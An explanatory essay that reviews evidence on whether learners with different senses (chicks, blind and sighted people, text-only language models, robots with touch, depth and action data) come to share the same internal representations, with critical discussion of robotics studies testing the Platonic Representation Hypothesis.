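Chicks can see well as soon as they hatch, so testing them avoids the problem of untrained eyes. Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024), in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, hatched chicks in complete darkness and left them for at least 24 hours with either smooth or bumpy cubes. The chicks then saw both kinds for the first time, behind a mesh. Of 103 chicks, 72 approached one of the cubes. Of the time they spent near either cube, chicks that had lived with smooth cubes spent 61% near the smooth one, while chicks that had lived with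 bumpy cubes spent 45% there.

These chicks had never seen and touched anything at the same time, so their brains must have developed some link between the senses without that experience. Evolution may well have produced the link, since their ancestors had both senses. This answers Molyneux's question, at least for chickens and for smooth and bumpy surfaces. A newly built robot has no such inherited link unless its developers supply one.

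### Animals and colours

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, come closest to comparing kernels between people. They asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. Within each group, they calculated the share of people who put each pair of animals in the same pile. The resulting table is a kernel for the group. They correlated the two groups' tables with each other, and each person's sorting with the sighted group's table.

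| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Average sighted person with rest of sighted group | Ease of description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed mostly on broad categories. When sorting by shape, both groups separated birds, sea animals and four-legged land animals. Within the four-legged animals, only sighted people put gorillas, bears, pandas and sloths together, apart from pigs and sheep. When sorting by texture, only sighted people made a separate group of hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs. The two groups agreed least about colour. Sighted people made piles of white, pink or black animals, but blind people's piles showed no such pattern. Blind people also hardly agreed with each other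 about colour (0.18), so they don't seem to share a different arrangement.

The last column of the table shows how consistently sighted people used the same few words to describe their piles. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which is the easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that it has a red breast.

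Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) object to this in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. People may not mention a colour even when it is easy to describe, as with yellow bananas. If sighted people rarely say what colour a hippo is, low agreement on colour doesn't show that blind people learn little from descriptions in general.

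The averages also hide differences between blind and sighted individuals. When participants ordered animals by size, the two groups' average orders were nearly identical, but individual blind people agreed with a separate sighted sample only 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only sighted people ranked bears above cows.

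Blind people know more about how colour works than about which colours particular things are. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people about 54 objects. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the blind participants named yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. Yet both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and two books to be different colours. They also reasoned similarly about invented objects from an imaginary island, which nobody could have seen or heard described before.

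The same split appears when people list the features that come to mind. In *Gestural and verbal evidence of conceptual representation differences in blind and sighted individuals*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people blind from birth or early life and a sighted group to list features of things. The blind participants listed fewer visual features and more features of shape, texture and animal sounds, but the researchers found no difference in how often the groups mentioned what a thing is for or what kind of thing it is.

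### Relations between colours that come from words

Colours can be arranged in a well-known circle, on which orange lies between red and yellow. Shepard and Cooper, in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), asked people to rank how similar pairs of nine colours were. Rankings based on the names alone produced the circle for everyone with any colour vision, including colour-blind people. When participants saw the colours, the colour-blind participants' circle collapsed in the red–green direction.

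A colour-blind person therefore has one kernel for colour words, which matches other people's, and another for the colours they see, which doesn't. A test that used only words would not reveal the difference. The totally blind participants also ranked the names, and all fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. Kim and colleagues cite other experiments that found more agreement, in which blind adults grouped warm colours together and cool colours together.

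People can also agree on a relation that does not hold in the physical world. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who had been blind from early in life judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. Red things are not generally heavier than yellow ones. If a language model made the same judgment, its agreement with both sighted and blind people would probably come from the way people talk.

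### Categories in the brain

In sighted people, the ventral temporal cortex, a late part of the visual system, responds in distinct patterns to faces, bodies, objects and scenes. In 2017, Job van den Hurk and colleagues tested whether this depends on sight by playing sounds related to these categories to 14 people born blind and recording their brain activity. From the blind participants' patterns, they could predict which category of picture a sighted person was looking at. The result also held for blind participants born without eyes, whose brains had never received a signal from light.

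This is strong evidence that coarse categories don't require visual experience, though four categories are too few to show anything about closely related ones. The cause of the brain's layout is harder to identify. It could develop because faces and scenes differ in ways that matter to anyone, sighted or blind, but it could also be inherited, for example through connections that form before birth.

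*Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* also found coarse agreement and finer disagreement, this time outside the visual areas. People born blind had clear specialization for living things in networks of the temporal and parietal lobes. But they judged how similar two birds or two mammals are differently from sighted people. Their judgements differed less for places and most for birds.

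The same colour word can activate different brain areas in blind and sighted people. Alfonso Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that in people born blind, "red" activated the same areas as "justice". Both words are abstract to someone who knows them only through language. He also said it is far from settled how similar blind and sighted people's concepts are.

### Models that have only read about the senses

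A language model trained only on text lacks every sense, so it is a more extreme case than a blind person. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 from 2023 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, in which bright colours help only one of the two do its job.

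All three gave more colours to things like the fairy-tale book. On average, a blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for another sighted person. The model's estimates correlated at 0.50 with those of either group. For the differences within pairs, the model's answers correlated at 0.60 with blind people's and only 0.23 with sighted people's, which was not significant. With 30 pairs this is no more than suggestive, but we would expect it if the model and the blind participants had learned from the same source.

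Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models how similar pairs of stimuli were in six areas of perception, including pitch, loudness, colour and taste. The models' answers correlated with people's in all six and reproduced the colour circle and the spiral on which notes an octave apart lie close together. This shows that text contains a lot of sensory structure. But the researchers described colours by their computer codes and tones by their frequencies, so the questions contained part of the answer.

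Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025), writing in *Nature Human Behaviour*, found a clearer limit when they compared models with human ratings of about 4,400 words. Some ratings, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, had little to do with the senses. Others covered how much people experience the meaning through each sense or through actions of the hand, foot or mouth. Models matched people best on the non-sensory ratings, less well on the sensory ratings and worst on the movement ratings. Models also trained on images did better on visual ratings. These models are now old and newer ones may do better, but the order is informative because a robot's data contain more about movement than anything else.

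The two results are compatible because a model can learn from text that orange lies between red and yellow without learning how much a person relies on sight, or on their hands, to know what something is.

### The tick, the bat and the overlap

Koepke and colleagues use Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the world as an animal perceives it, to dispute the claim that all learners approach one representation. If the *Umwelten* of a tick and a bat are so different, there may be no single representation that both would reach by learning more. They also cite the psychologist James Gibson, who argued in 1979 that perception depends on what an animal can do in its surroundings. In their view, images and text are also overlapping *Umwelten*.

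Supporters of the structure view can reply that different worlds may have the same structure where they overlap. A bat using echoes and a person using their fingers can both detect that a ball has no corners. Similarly, the colour-blind participants' circle collapsed in only one direction, so losing one distinction didn't scramble the others. On this reply, Uexküll's argument is about how much information two learners share, which the theory already treats as a limit on agreement.

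Gibson's point is harder to answer by studying people who lack a sense. Two animals could sense exactly the same things about a cup and still have reason to group it differently, if one can lift it and the other can only sit in it. Studies of blindness can't test this, because blind people pick up cups, fill them and drink from them as sighted people do.

### From people to robots

Evidence from blind people may not carry over to a warehouse robot. Blind people have the same body plan as the people around them and mostly use things for the same purposes. Their brains also evolved in animals with eyes, and the findings on the chicks and on people born without eyes suggest that some of the brain's organization is innate. A gripper model that starts from random numbers has neither a human body nor an evolved brain.

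Language is the biggest difference between people who lack a sense and a robot with other senses. A person born blind hears about cups, colours and elephants from sighted people for years, and so learns from a record that other people have selected. Most of the studies of knowledge also used verbal questions, so they measured the part of knowledge that language conveys best. No one would tell a robot trained only on touch and force that a robin is a bird, so it couldn't use that fact to infer that robins have wings.

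Disagreement between blind and sighted people is therefore more useful evidence than agreement. If they group four-legged animals differently despite sharing a language, a human body and an evolved brain, a robot that shares none of these will probably differ at least as much on whatever its sensors miss. Their agreement on broad categories is a much weaker reason to expect a robot to learn the same representations. The best evidence of agreement comes from tests that used objects instead of words, but even there, the children who learned to match touch with sight within days had brains prepared for both senses.

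## Robots, touch and action

In 2024, Huh and colleagues conceded that robotics did not yet show the convergence they had found in vision and language. Researchers have since begun to measure convergence in robotics, but mostly in robots whose models were first trained on web data. Hou, Li and colleagues explain in *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) that developers build general-purpose robot controllers by taking a model pretrained on images and text and training it further on recordings of robots, so that it outputs movements. The resulting vision-language-action model (VLA) gets much of its knowledge from the web. It is therefore a poor stand-in for a warehouse robot that has only its own sensors, but it can show what happens to web-trained representations when a robot starts using them.

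### Comparing pictures with movements

In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) treat a robot's movements as another projection of the world. They reason that if the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds, better robot models should represent two scenes as similar when they call for similar movements. Scenes that call for similar movements don't always look alike, and scenes that look alike can call for different ones. An arm lifts a cup and a tin of the same diameter in much the same way, although they look different. It needs different movements to lift a cup from the sink and the same cup from a high shelf, although the two scenes look alike.

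The researchers used recordings of people steering robot arms by remote control. From each recording, they gave a model one random video frame and the written instruction, then averaged its output into a single vector. They compared these vectors with the recorded movements, represented by the position, angle and opening of the gripper over the next h time steps. To compare two movements, they stretched or compressed the recordings in time so that the same motion at different speeds counted as similar.

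Each episode has ten nearest neighbours by picture and instruction, and ten by movement. The researchers' score, S², measures how much the two lists overlap. It is a variant of the neighbour score that also accounts for how similar the shared neighbours are in the model's representation. They then checked whether models with a higher S² were better at controlling robots.

| Models | Number of models | Correlation between S² and task success |
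| --- | --- | --- |
| VLAs, tested in simulation | 12 | 0.717 |
| Image–language models before robot training, with success measured after it | 8 | 0.681 |
| Controllers built on video generators, tested in simulation | 6 | 0.718 |
| Controllers tested on real robots | 5 | 0.831 |

The second row is the most useful for developers because it suggests they could choose a promising model before paying for robot training. The same eight models' scores on answering questions about pictures did not predict success (−0.154).

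All these samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the 12 VLAs runs from 0.44 to 0.91, and five of the 12 are variants of one system. Without those five, the correlation falls to 0.526 and is no longer significant. The real-robot result has the highest correlation, 0.831, but the weakest support. Three of the five controllers are versions of the same model, and the result depends on comparing 110 time steps (about seven seconds of movement), a length that Xie and colleagues call exploratory. With the seven steps they had specified in advance, the correlation was 0.429 (p = 0.236).

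They also ran a control in which S² should fail. Three of the video-based controllers operate two-armed robots. For these three, S² correlated with success at 0.999 when the recorded movements came from a two-armed robot, and at 0.246 when they came from a one-armed robot. Xie and colleagues conclude that S² depends on the robot's body. Three points can't establish this, because calculating the usual margin of error for a correlation requires dividing by the square root of n − 3, which is zero here. The two sets of recordings also differ in format, since one lists joint angles and the other lists the gripper's position. For the 12 VLAs, recordings from two different one-armed robots gave nearly the same correlation, about 0.7, so a modest change of body seems to matter little.

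### How much of the fit comes from the web

Even if every correlation held up in larger samples, S² would not measure convergence in the sense the opening question requires. The recorded movement is raw data, and nobody trained a network on it to check which episodes the network represents as similar. The study therefore compares one learned representation with a set of measurements. It shows how well web-derived features fit movement, but a robot that learned without the web might learn quite different features that fit equally well or better.

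Much of the fit existed before any robot training. Three ordinary image encoders trained on web data, including CLIP, had an average S² of 0.0246 on 6,000 episodes. The image encoders inside the 12 VLAs averaged 0.0278. This gives some support to the structure view, since features learned from photographs taken for other purposes are related to how a robot arm moves.

However, the relation may be simpler than it sounds. At the shortest setting, the "movement" is a single reading of the arm's pose a fifteenth of a second after the picture, and S² still correlates with the VLAs' success at 0.692. A model could do well on S² by registering how the arm in the picture is bent, without representing anything about what handling the cup requires. Ignoring the gripper's position didn't weaken the correlation, but the gripper's angle and opening are also visible in the picture.

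The scores are also low. The 12 VLAs score between 0.017 and 0.036 at seven time steps, on a scale where perfect agreement would be about 1. Scores of around 0.5 appear only in a simulated collection of about 500 episodes from 50 tasks, where a vector for the written instruction alone scored between 0.33 and 0.47. Episodes of the same task have similar instructions and similar movements, so most of this agreement is coarse. Agreement between images and captions also appears much stronger in a small collection.

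The most informative comparison is between two VLAs that started from the same image–language model and had the same robot training, except that the image encoder was frozen in one of them, so training could change only the rest of the network. The frozen version had a 41% lower S² and a 40% lower success rate. Xie and colleagues interpret this to mean that freezing prevents a gain in alignment, but their figures suggest that training with a frozen encoder also reduces the alignment already there. The shared starting model had an S² of 0.019 before robot training, which rose to 0.025 when the whole network was trained and fell to 0.014 when the encoder was frozen.

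If web training had already produced the representation a robot needs, further training should change the image encoder little, and freezing it should do little harm. This pair of models suggests that robot data do change the representation, and in a useful way. But it is only one pair, and we can't tell from S² how far the representation moved. Training may have changed only a few neighbours that matter for gripping, or it may have rearranged objects throughout. Comparing the encoder's neighbour lists before and after training would distinguish these cases.

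Another of their results suggests that web features matter less as robot data accumulate. Other researchers had tested fourteen frozen image encoders on 21 simulated tasks. The correlation between an encoder's S² and success was 0.677 when controllers learned from very few demonstrations, and 0.236 when they learned from the largest number. A controller with enough data can apparently compensate for features that fit movement badly, so it can succeed without features that score high on S².

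### Networks that predict what happens next

A robot that can predict the results of its actions has more need to represent physical structure than one that only recognizes objects. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested whether learning to predict makes networks more alike. Their world models are networks that predict the next observation from recent observations and an action. They expected world models trained in the same environment to converge even if they received their visual input in different forms.

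Each of their models has a frozen image encoder, which turns video frames into vectors, and a smaller network, the predictor, which learns to predict the next frame's vectors. They used seven encoders: four sizes of DINOv2, one trained on captioned images (SigLIP), one trained to fill in hidden parts of images (MAE), and a ResNet, an older design built from local filters. For each encoder, they trained a predictor in each of five simulated environments. Two involve moving a point, one through a maze and the other past a wall. Another involves pushing a T-shaped block, and the last two involve a rope and a pile of granules.

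Li and colleagues compared the predictors' internal representations using the mutual nearest-neighbour score, with the predictor that used the smallest DINOv2 model as a fixed reference. The other DINOv2 predictors agreed with it most from the start. The SigLIP and MAE predictors started further away and moved closer over ten rounds of training in most environments, while the ResNet predictor stayed far from the rest. The paper shows these scores only as plots. In runs of up to 50 rounds, the predictors ranked in roughly the same order of agreement, but agreement sometimes fell with further training.

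Learning to predict the same events seems to have produced some of the agreement among the predictors, as supporters of the structure view would expect. The encoders already agreed with one another to some extent, but the predictors probably did not just preserve that agreement. After one round of training, the predictors usually agreed less than their encoders did, and by the tenth round their agreement had often recovered. In some environments, the predictors had meanwhile become less similar to their own encoders.

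Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three layers of another through small trained adapters. They then had a planner test actions in the combined model and measured how often the planner reached the goal.

| First three layers from | Last three layers from | Success in the maze | Success past the wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
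| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

Every combination worked fairly well in the maze, but those that began with MAE's layers failed almost completely in the wall task. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to MAE's weaker planning, but the intact MAE model reached the goal in more than half of its attempts, so weaker planning alone can't explain the near-total failure. MAE's early layers seem to represent the scene in a way that the other two models can't use, at least through a small adapter.

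In the maze, the ResNet's model reached the goal 76% of the time, slightly more often than the three larger DINOv2 models, even though the ResNet's neighbours matched the reference least. Two networks can evidently predict the same simple world well enough to act in it and still organize it differently. Some of the mismatch may arise because the ResNet's output, unlike the others', doesn't divide the image into patches.

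For the warehouse robot, the main limitation is that Li and colleagues varied the encoders but not the data. All the predictors in an environment learned from the same data, and all the encoders had already learned from photographs. The study therefore supports the claim that a shared task and shared events make networks more alike. It doesn't compare models that learned from different events, such as one trained on footage of an arm pushing blocks at random and another trained on footage of the arm tidying them.

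### Shapes without photographs

Depth sensors give a robot a point cloud, a list of positions on the surfaces around it. In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Hadgi, Moschella and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of network only on the shapes of digital objects and compared them with text models. They used Objaverse, a collection of over 800,000 three-dimensional models, and tested the networks on objects from 1,156 categories, paired with machine-written captions. This comes closer than the VLA studies to testing what a learner with another sense would learn on its own.

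The shape networks agreed only weakly with the text models. The highest CKA was 0.12, between a shape network and the text half of CLIP, which had learned from captioned images. The same network reached 0.04 with RoBERTa, which had learned from text alone. Hadgi and colleagues contrast this with the roughly 0.30 to 0.48 that Huh and colleagues reported for image and text models. The contrast suggests that shape and text models agree much less than image and text models do, though the comparison is inexact because the two studies used different items and CKA depends on the number of items and the length of the vectors.

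Hadgi and colleagues then asked whether a small part of the two representations might match even though the whole did not. Using 30,000 known pairs of shapes and captions, they found the 50 directions in each representation that correlated best with the other, discarded the rest, and fitted a linear map from one to the other. They tested this by matching 500 new shapes with their captions, a task where guessing gets 0.2% right. For the best-matched shape network and CLIP, accuracy rose from 15.8% with the full representations to 30.8% with the 50 directions. For RoBERTa, it rose from 7.8% to 23.2%.

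So the shape and text networks share some structure that nobody trained them to share. The captions were new, so the fitted formula can't have memorized them. But finding the shared structure took thousands of known pairs and a search specifically for whatever the two networks had in common.

The shape network's neighbours make it easy to see what it represents outside the shared part. It returned stacks of square shapes for a model of a computer chip. After the reduction to 50 directions, the neighbours matched better by kind of object, and it returned other animals for a sheep. These are selected examples, but they resemble the way the invented robot places a cup next to a tin of the same diameter.

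The low agreement may not come from the sense itself. These networks learned from one object at a time, mostly by filling in hidden parts of a shape or matching two partial views of it. They couldn't learn to connect a cup with a saucer, because the two never appeared together. A robot whose depth sensor recorded whole kitchens might learn this association from shape alone. People also decided which objects to model, so changing the sense and the surroundings was enough to lower agreement even with human selection still present.

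Robots seldom use shape networks of this kind. *On the Efficacy of Self-Supervised Point Cloud Encoders* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) reports that models connecting point clouds with language usually rely on encoders already aligned with images and text, and it studies encoders without that alignment as an alternative that needs fewer resources. *Any3D-VLA* (2026) describes a controller that adds a point-cloud encoder to DINOv2 and SigLIP and keeps both web-trained encoders frozen. If such a robot's representations agreed with a web model's, its depth sensor would account for little of the agreement.

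### Touch encoders and where their agreement comes from

Many touch sensors contain a small camera behind a soft gel that covers the robot's fingertip. The camera records how the gel deforms when it presses against something. The readings are images, but they show details such as the curve of a cup's rim or the grain of a carton's cardboard, which have little to do with what photographers choose to capture.

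Sparsh is one of the most widely tested encoders for such sensors. According to *Evaluating Tactile Foundation Models for End-to-End Imitation Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), its developers trained versions of it on more than 460,000 touch images from several sensors, using MAE, DINO, DINOv2 and a JEPA. Researchers also use these methods for photographs, so comparing Sparsh with DINOv2 could keep the type of objective constant while changing the data. Two other touch encoders are less suitable for this comparison. T3 learned from over three million readings by 13 sensors, but for 11 specified tasks, and AnyTouch's training explicitly aligns touch with other modalities.

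Other projects use web-trained networks from the start. *TacGen* (2026) gives both photographs and touch images to frozen DINOv2 encoders, then trains small networks to align the two sets of vectors. Any match between touch and vision therefore depends on both DINOv2's web training and the added training. *Investigating Vision Foundational Models for Tactile Representation Learning* (2023) further trained three copies of a vision network on readings from three different touch sensors and found that their early features looked alike. The paper attributes this similarity to the networks recovering the same surface properties. Since all three started as the same vision network, they may also have kept some of its early features.

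Training can also create agreement between sensors that work in different ways. *TactX* (2026) recorded the same contacts with three kinds of touch sensor and trained a network to give paired readings similar vectors. The paired vectors became well aligned, which shows that the readings share enough information to be matched and is useful to an engineer who wants to replace a sensor. However, an encoder that was not trained to match the readings might organize them differently.

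The choice of training pairs determines much of what a touch encoder represents. The survey *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026) points out that an encoder learns to ignore whatever differs between the two members of a pair. If a developer pairs readings of one contact from two sensors, the encoder learns to ignore the type of sensor. If the developer pairs each touch with a simultaneous photograph, nothing in training makes the encoder keep information that the photograph doesn't show, such as whether a closed carton is full. Two robots with identical grippers and experiences could therefore learn different kernels if their training pairs differed.

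A model trained on touch, vision and language can still match some pairs of them more accurately than others. *TouchAI* (2024) reports that one such model matched touch to vision with 79.5% accuracy, touch to language with 36.7%, and vision to language with 28.4%. Since vision matched language even less accurately than touch did, the low touch-to-language score doesn't show that words convey touch badly. The problem may be the text labels, since another model wrote about 90% of them.

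Touch also can't distinguish some things that sight can. In *Connecting Touch and Vision via Cross-Modal Prediction* (2019), researchers used a network to predict, from a touch reading, where on a pictured object a sensor was pressing. They found that predicting the exact place was unrealistic, because different places, and even different objects, can feel the same. Conversely, a gripper can detect weight and softness that a photograph does not show. To account for this, *TouchBench* (2026) sorts questions about objects by whether a picture is enough to answer them. Without similar sorting, high agreement between a touch encoder and a vision model could come entirely from shape, which both senses register.

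### A robot changes the events it records

Unlike a photographer, who chooses among events, a robot causes many of the events in its own data. Mastrogiovanni's *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) traces this idea to work on active perception from the 1980s, which held that perceiving can't be separated from the actions that bring in the information. This matters when comparing kernels because a robot can change how often two things occur together by getting better at its job.

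Suppose a robot quickly lifts 100 full cups and 100 empty ones. Forty full cups and ten empty ones slip, so the odds ratio between being full and slipping is (40 × 90)/(60 × 10), or 6. The robot then learns to lift full cups slowly, after which only ten of them slip, and the odds ratio falls to (10 × 90)/(90 × 10), or 1. In the robot's new data, full cups are no more likely to slip than empty ones, although nothing about cups or gravity has changed.

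A photographer affects the selection rate s(a, b) in the PMI formula, while the robot has changed P(a, b) itself. A learner that only counted co-occurrences would lose the association between weight and slipping. One that also recorded how fast the arm moved could keep it, but only if the robot still sometimes lifted a full cup quickly. Agreement with the web model would depend on how much the robot experiments as well as on what it can sense.

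Today's robots seldom choose their own data either. DROID, one of the collections that Xie and colleagues used, contains 95,658 episodes from 564 scenes in offices, kitchens and homes, and people steered the arm in all of them. *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* describes a touch encoder that learned from two and a half hours of a robot's "play", but a person directed that play too. Such data come from a different sense and different events than web data do, but human interests still shape them. If a robot trained on DROID represented cups in the same way as a web model, part of the reason might be that the person steering the arm had picked up the cup by its handle.

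### Which differences a task can detect

A robot's tasks also affect which distinctions are worth representing. Mastrogiovanni illustrates this with two agents that watch an object approach the place where one has to hand it over. Suppose the first estimates that the object is 2 metres away and moving at 0.5 metres per second, so the object will arrive in 4 seconds. The second represents only the time remaining, which it also estimates as 4 seconds. Their representations differ, but both can be converted into the same arrival time.

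If the agents only need to move at the same moment, this agreement is enough. It is not enough if they have to catch the object. Should it actually arrive after 3 seconds, they would still agree perfectly and would both miss it. They need one more piece of information from the world, such as the moment when the object passes a marker. Mastrogiovanni states the general condition as

$$\Omega_C(q) \subseteq [q]_\Theta.$$

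Here q is the pair of converted representations. The set on the left contains every pair that the agents can't distinguish from q by comparing notes, and the set on the right contains every pair that leads to the same result as q in the task. Comparing notes is enough when the left set lies within the right set, which is true in the first task but not in the second.

The theory has only been worked out for simple cases like this one, but it bears on both halves of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Two systems can agree and both be wrong about the world, so resemblance alone doesn't show that they represent reality. They can also cooperate successfully while disagreeing about things their task never tests. A robot and a web model might need to agree on which object is the cup, but not on whether it is more like a saucer or a tin.

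Mastrogiovanni connects this to bisimulation, which simplifies an agent's description of its world by merging two situations if every action has equivalent results in both. For a robot that only moves things from one shelf to another, a cup and a tin of the same size, weight and grip would count as the same object. The robot would have to distinguish them if it also had to pour water into them. A language model distinguishes them anyway, because people use different words in different situations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* likewise suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need an analysis based on tasks and activity.

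Some robots have an additional reason to need the right distances between vectors, because they use those distances to plan. In the world-model study, the planner chooses actions by measuring how close the predicted vector is to the goal's vector. If two very different arrangements of blocks had similar vectors, it would choose badly even if every prediction were accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why MAE's models planned worse than DINOv2's despite a prediction error about a hundred times smaller. The two errors aren't on a common scale, because each model predicts its own encoder's vectors, but the argument about planning doesn't depend on comparing them. Agents can represent the same information with different distances, but an agent that plans by distance needs distances that suit its goals.

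### Gravity, contact and object permanence

Supporters of the structure view can reply that physics limits a robot's choice of tasks and actions, because it is the same for every body. A gripper can't pass through a cup, an unsupported cup will fall, and a cup that rolls behind a carton still exists. Any robot that handles objects has to allow for these facts, whether it has one arm or two and whether it sees, feels or measures depth.

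This reply is strongest for properties that have many effects. Weight affects the load on a wrist joint, how far a gel fingertip deforms, how long a moving arm takes to stop, and whether people in photographs use both hands. Even if a robot's careful lifting hid the link between weight and slipping, the other effects would remain. For the same reason, word vectors still recover the circle of the months after researchers delete the direct evidence. A web model and a robot might therefore both represent weight.

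Where the two models differ, the web model may also have less relevant information. Hou and colleagues note that many robot tasks depend on contact and dynamics, which pretraining centred on language doesn't capture by itself. The frozen-encoder result is compatible with this, since training on movement may have corrected for what the web data left out. If so, more robot data would make the two models more alike, and much of the change would be in the web model.

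A robot can learn that some objects are more similar than others only from properties that differ between them, such as weight, stiffness or an open top, and not from physical laws that apply to them all. Cups, bowls, tins and cartons all fall when dropped and continue to exist when out of sight, so these facts can't make a cup more similar to a bowl than to a tin. How much each property counts depends on what the robot can sense and what it has to do. Gravity is the same for a robot that serves soup and one that stacks closed boxes, but only the robot that serves soup has much reason to represent cups and bowls as similar.
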